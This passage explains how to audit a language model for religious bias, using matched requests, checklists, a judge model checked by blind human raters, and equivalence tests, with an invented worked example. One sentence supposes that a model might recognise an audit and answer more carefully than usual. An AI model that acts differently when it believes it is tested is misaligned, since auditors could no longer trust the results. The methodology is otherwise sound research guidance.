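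The omission study's finding that models seldom mention religion holds up, but the percentages Axios reported probably overstate the gap because of how the researchers selected the questions. The selection also reflects some faiths more than others, with 26 of the final 150 questions coming from Latter-day Saint materials and 5 from Jewish contributors.

The sermon experiment and BBQ cannot rank religions by how well models treat them, because a sermon that is harder to read is not necessarily worse, and BBQ tests a different accusation for each group.

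### Designing an audit

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by making decisions before collecting replies. Meyer and colleagues found that a tester can manufacture a personality profile for a model by choosing which items to count. An auditor could unintentionally distort a religion's results in the same way by dropping items that look unsuitable after seeing the scores.

The auditor first names one construct and one standard of equality. Here, the construct is how useful a model's reply is when someone asks for help with an ordinary problem and mentions their own religion. The standard is that replies may differ where religious practice differs, but should be equally useful to the people who asked. Stated warmth and unprompted mentions of religion are different constructs and would need separate scores.

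The auditor next chooses which religions to include. Six religions give 15 pairs to compare and 14 give 91, so a longer list needs far more data. The list should include some small religions, since training text probably covers them least. Each request should state the branch and the level of practice, such as "a practising Sunni Muslim", so that these details are not left to the model. The auditor also includes a version of each request that names no religion.

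Members of each religion then help to write the matched requests. They propose situations, and the auditor keeps only those that occur in every religion on the list, such as asking an employer for time off for a holy day. Atheists would need a separate set of situations. For each request, the members also write a checklist of what a useful reply contains, under the same five headings for every religion:

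- correct facts
- attention to the actual problem
- a workable next step
- a suitable tone
- no stereotypes

Each heading is worth up to two points, so scores run from 0 to 10. Replies can earn points under the same heading with different content. For facts, a reply to a Muslim might mention that the date of Eid depends on the moon, and a reply to a Methodist might mention that Good Friday is a working day in some places.

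A pretest on a model outside the audit shows which requests do not work. If nearly every reply scores 10, the request cannot reveal a gap between religions, and the auditor drops it for all of them. Members of each faith should also explain in their own words what the request asks for, because a misunderstanding may affect only one religion. The auditor also uses the pretest to measure how much scores vary and decide how many requests to write.

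In the main test, the auditor sends the requests in random order, each in a new conversation. Half of the requests name the religion, and half imply it through a detail such as a person's name or place of worship. If the audit also includes rating questions, half the statements should be compliments and half criticisms, and the order of the options should be reversed in half of the requests. A refusal scores 0 because it is useless to someone who asked for help with, for example, a funeral. The auditor also reports the refusal rate for each religion.

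Each request needs several wordings, preferably by different writers. For other languages, two bilingual members of each religion can translate the requests independently and resolve any disagreements with a third. The auditor should analyse each language separately before combining results, since a gap in one language can reverse in another.

An audit of 20 models, six religions and 34 requests, with five wordings of each request and two replies to each wording, would produce 40,800 replies in one language. That is far too many for people to score, so a judge model scores them all. People who do not know which model wrote each reply then score a random sample of 100 replies for each religion. These raters should include both members of that religion and outsiders. If the differences between the judge's scores and theirs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 100 replies are enough to estimate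 the judge's average error for that religion to within about 0.16 points.

The auditor subtracts that error from the judge's average. If the judge gives replies to Hindus an average of 7.4 but scores 0.3 points higher than people do, the corrected average is 7.1. The instructions to the judge should describe the checklist and not mention bias. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that framing the judge's task as detecting bias may have influenced their results.

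### The analysis model

The auditor analyses each model separately, and splits every score into seven parts:

score = overall mean + religion + item + religion-by-item + wording + judge + error

In symbols, for religion g, item j, wording w and judge k, this is

X = μ + b_g + a_j + c_jg + v_w + q_k + ε

An item here is one of the matched requests, and a judge can be a model or a person.

| Term | What the auditor learns |
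|---|---|
| μ, overall mean | How useful the model's replies are in general |
| b_g, religion | The gap between two religions, which is the difference between their values of b |
| a_j, item | Which requests the model handles badly for everyone |
| c_jg, religion-by-item | Whether the gap is similar across requests or depends on the subject |
| v_w, wording | How sensitive the model is to phrasing |
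| q_k, judge | Whether judges differ in strictness |
| ε, error | How much replies vary by chance |

An auditor with enough data should add wording-by-religion and judge-by-religion interaction terms, because without them a judge's preference for one religion would look like the language model's.

The religion-by-item term also determines how certain a gap is. If the audit has J requests and n replies to each request for each religion, the standard error of a gap is approximately

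√(2σ_c²/J + 2σ_ε²/(Jn))

where σ_c and σ_ε are the standard deviations of the religion-by-item effects and the error. Suppose they are 0.5 and 1.2, with 34 requests and 10 replies to each. The standard error is then 0.15. Doubling the number of replies reduces it only to 0.14, but doubling the number of requests reduces it to 0.11.

### How small a gap is small enough

No model will score exactly the same for two religions, so the auditor has to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter. One way to choose this limit is to show people pairs of replies from the pretest and ask which is more useful. If most people notice a difference only when the scores are at least half a point apart, 0.5 is a reasonable limit.

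An ordinary significance test cannot show that two religions get equal treatment. It starts by assuming there is no gap, so a small, badly designed audit will usually find no significant gap. An equivalence test starts by assuming the gap is at least as large as a chosen limit, and requires evidence against that. Drug regulators use the same method to decide whether the body absorbs a generic medicine in much the same way as the original.

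The test checks separately whether the data rule out a gap of +0.5 or more and whether they rule out a gap of −0.5 or less. If each check uses a 5% error rate, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5. This interval can therefore lead to three verdicts.

| 90% interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely between −0.5 and +0.5 | Nearly equal |
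| Entirely above +0.5 or entirely below −0.5 | Unequal |
| Anything else | Undecided |

An interval from +0.1 to +0.3 counts as nearly equal because the auditor has already decided that a gap this small does not matter, even though it is probably real.

The number of requests needed depends on how much the gap varies across requests. If the true gap is zero and s is the standard deviation of the gaps, an audit needs about 8.6 × s²/limit² requests for an 80% chance of showing near-equality. With s at 1.0, that is 34 requests for a limit of 0.5 and 137 for a limit of 0.25.

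### A worked audit

This invented example has only eight requests, to keep the arithmetic short. The auditor tests one model and plans to compare each of three other religious groups with Methodists. The auditor decided in advance to group the requests into four about practical matters and four about personal ones. Each request has five wordings, and the auditor collects two replies to each wording for each of the four religions. That makes 320 replies, few enough for people to score them all.

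The ten replies to Sikhs who wanted a condolence note scored 7, 7, 6, 8, 7, 6, 7, 8, 6 and 7, for an average of 6.9. The table shows the average for every request.

| Request | Methodists | Catholics | Sikhs | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time off for a holy day | 7.8 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| Food for a family celebration | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Finding a congregation | 8.0 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
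| Explaining a festival | 8.2 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Condolence note | 7.6 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Funeral speech | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Quarrel over a wedding | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Child who stopped attending services | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Average | 7.50 | 7.55 | 6.60 | 7.50 |

For each comparison, the auditor subtracts the Methodist score from the other group's score on every request. For Sikhs, the eight gaps range from −0.6 to −1.2 and average −0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Dividing 0.20 by √8 gives a standard error of 0.07. With eight requests, a 90% interval extends 1.895 standard errors, or 0.13 points, on each side of the average.

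| Compared with Methodists | Average gap | Standard deviation of gaps | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | +0.05 | 0.18 | −0.07 to +0.17 | Nearly equal |
| Sikhs | −0.90 | 0.20 | −1.03 to −0.77 | Unequal |
| Muslims | 0.00 | 1.03 | −0.69 to +0.69 | No ranking |

Allowing for three comparisons with the Bonferroni correction would widen each interval by about 40% but leave the verdicts unchanged.

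Muslims and Methodists have the same average score, but the model gives Muslims more useful replies than Methodists on all four practical requests and less useful ones on all four personal requests. The religion-by-item term measures this variation. Muslims' score of 8.8 for time off is the sum of the overall mean (7.29), the effect of the religion (0.21), the effect of the request (0.59) and the religion-by-item term (0.71). For the condolence note, the religion-by-item term is −0.59.

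The average gap is +0.95 on the practical requests, with a 90% interval from +0.70 to +1.20. On the personal requests it is −0.95, with an interval from −1.10 to −0.80. Both intervals lie beyond the limit, in opposite directions, so the auditor reports unequal treatment on both kinds of request and does not rank the two religions.

More data would not fix the overall ranking. With enough requests of both kinds, the interval around zero would shrink until the two religions passed as nearly equal, although a Muslim who needed a funeral speech would still get a worse one. This can happen with real data. In Qwen's results for Hindu and Christian norms, the overall gap is 0.3 points and its 90% interval extends about 4.4 points on each side, so the two religions would pass an equivalence test with a limit of 5 points, despite the 21-point gap on taboos.

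### What the audit could not show

The audit would not show why the model gives Sikhs less useful replies, but a developer could repeat it on the base model to see whether post-training caused the difference.

The scores also depend on the people who wrote the checklists. If the Sikh members all came from one country, a reply suited to Sikhs elsewhere might lose points. Their checklist might also be stricter than the Methodist one. Having outsiders score some of the replies to both groups would help detect this, but they may not know what a Sikh family needs.

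A matched request also lacks the personal history and follow-up questions of a real conversation, and the model might recognise it as a test and respond more carefully than usual. Company instructions, stored memories and later versions of the model could change the replies, so the verdicts apply only to the version and settings the auditor tested.

The audit also would not show how the replies affect the people who receive them. A half-point difference in score that readers notice in a pretest may have no effect on a funeral, while one wrong sentence about burial rules could matter a great deal yet lower a reply's score by only a point or two.
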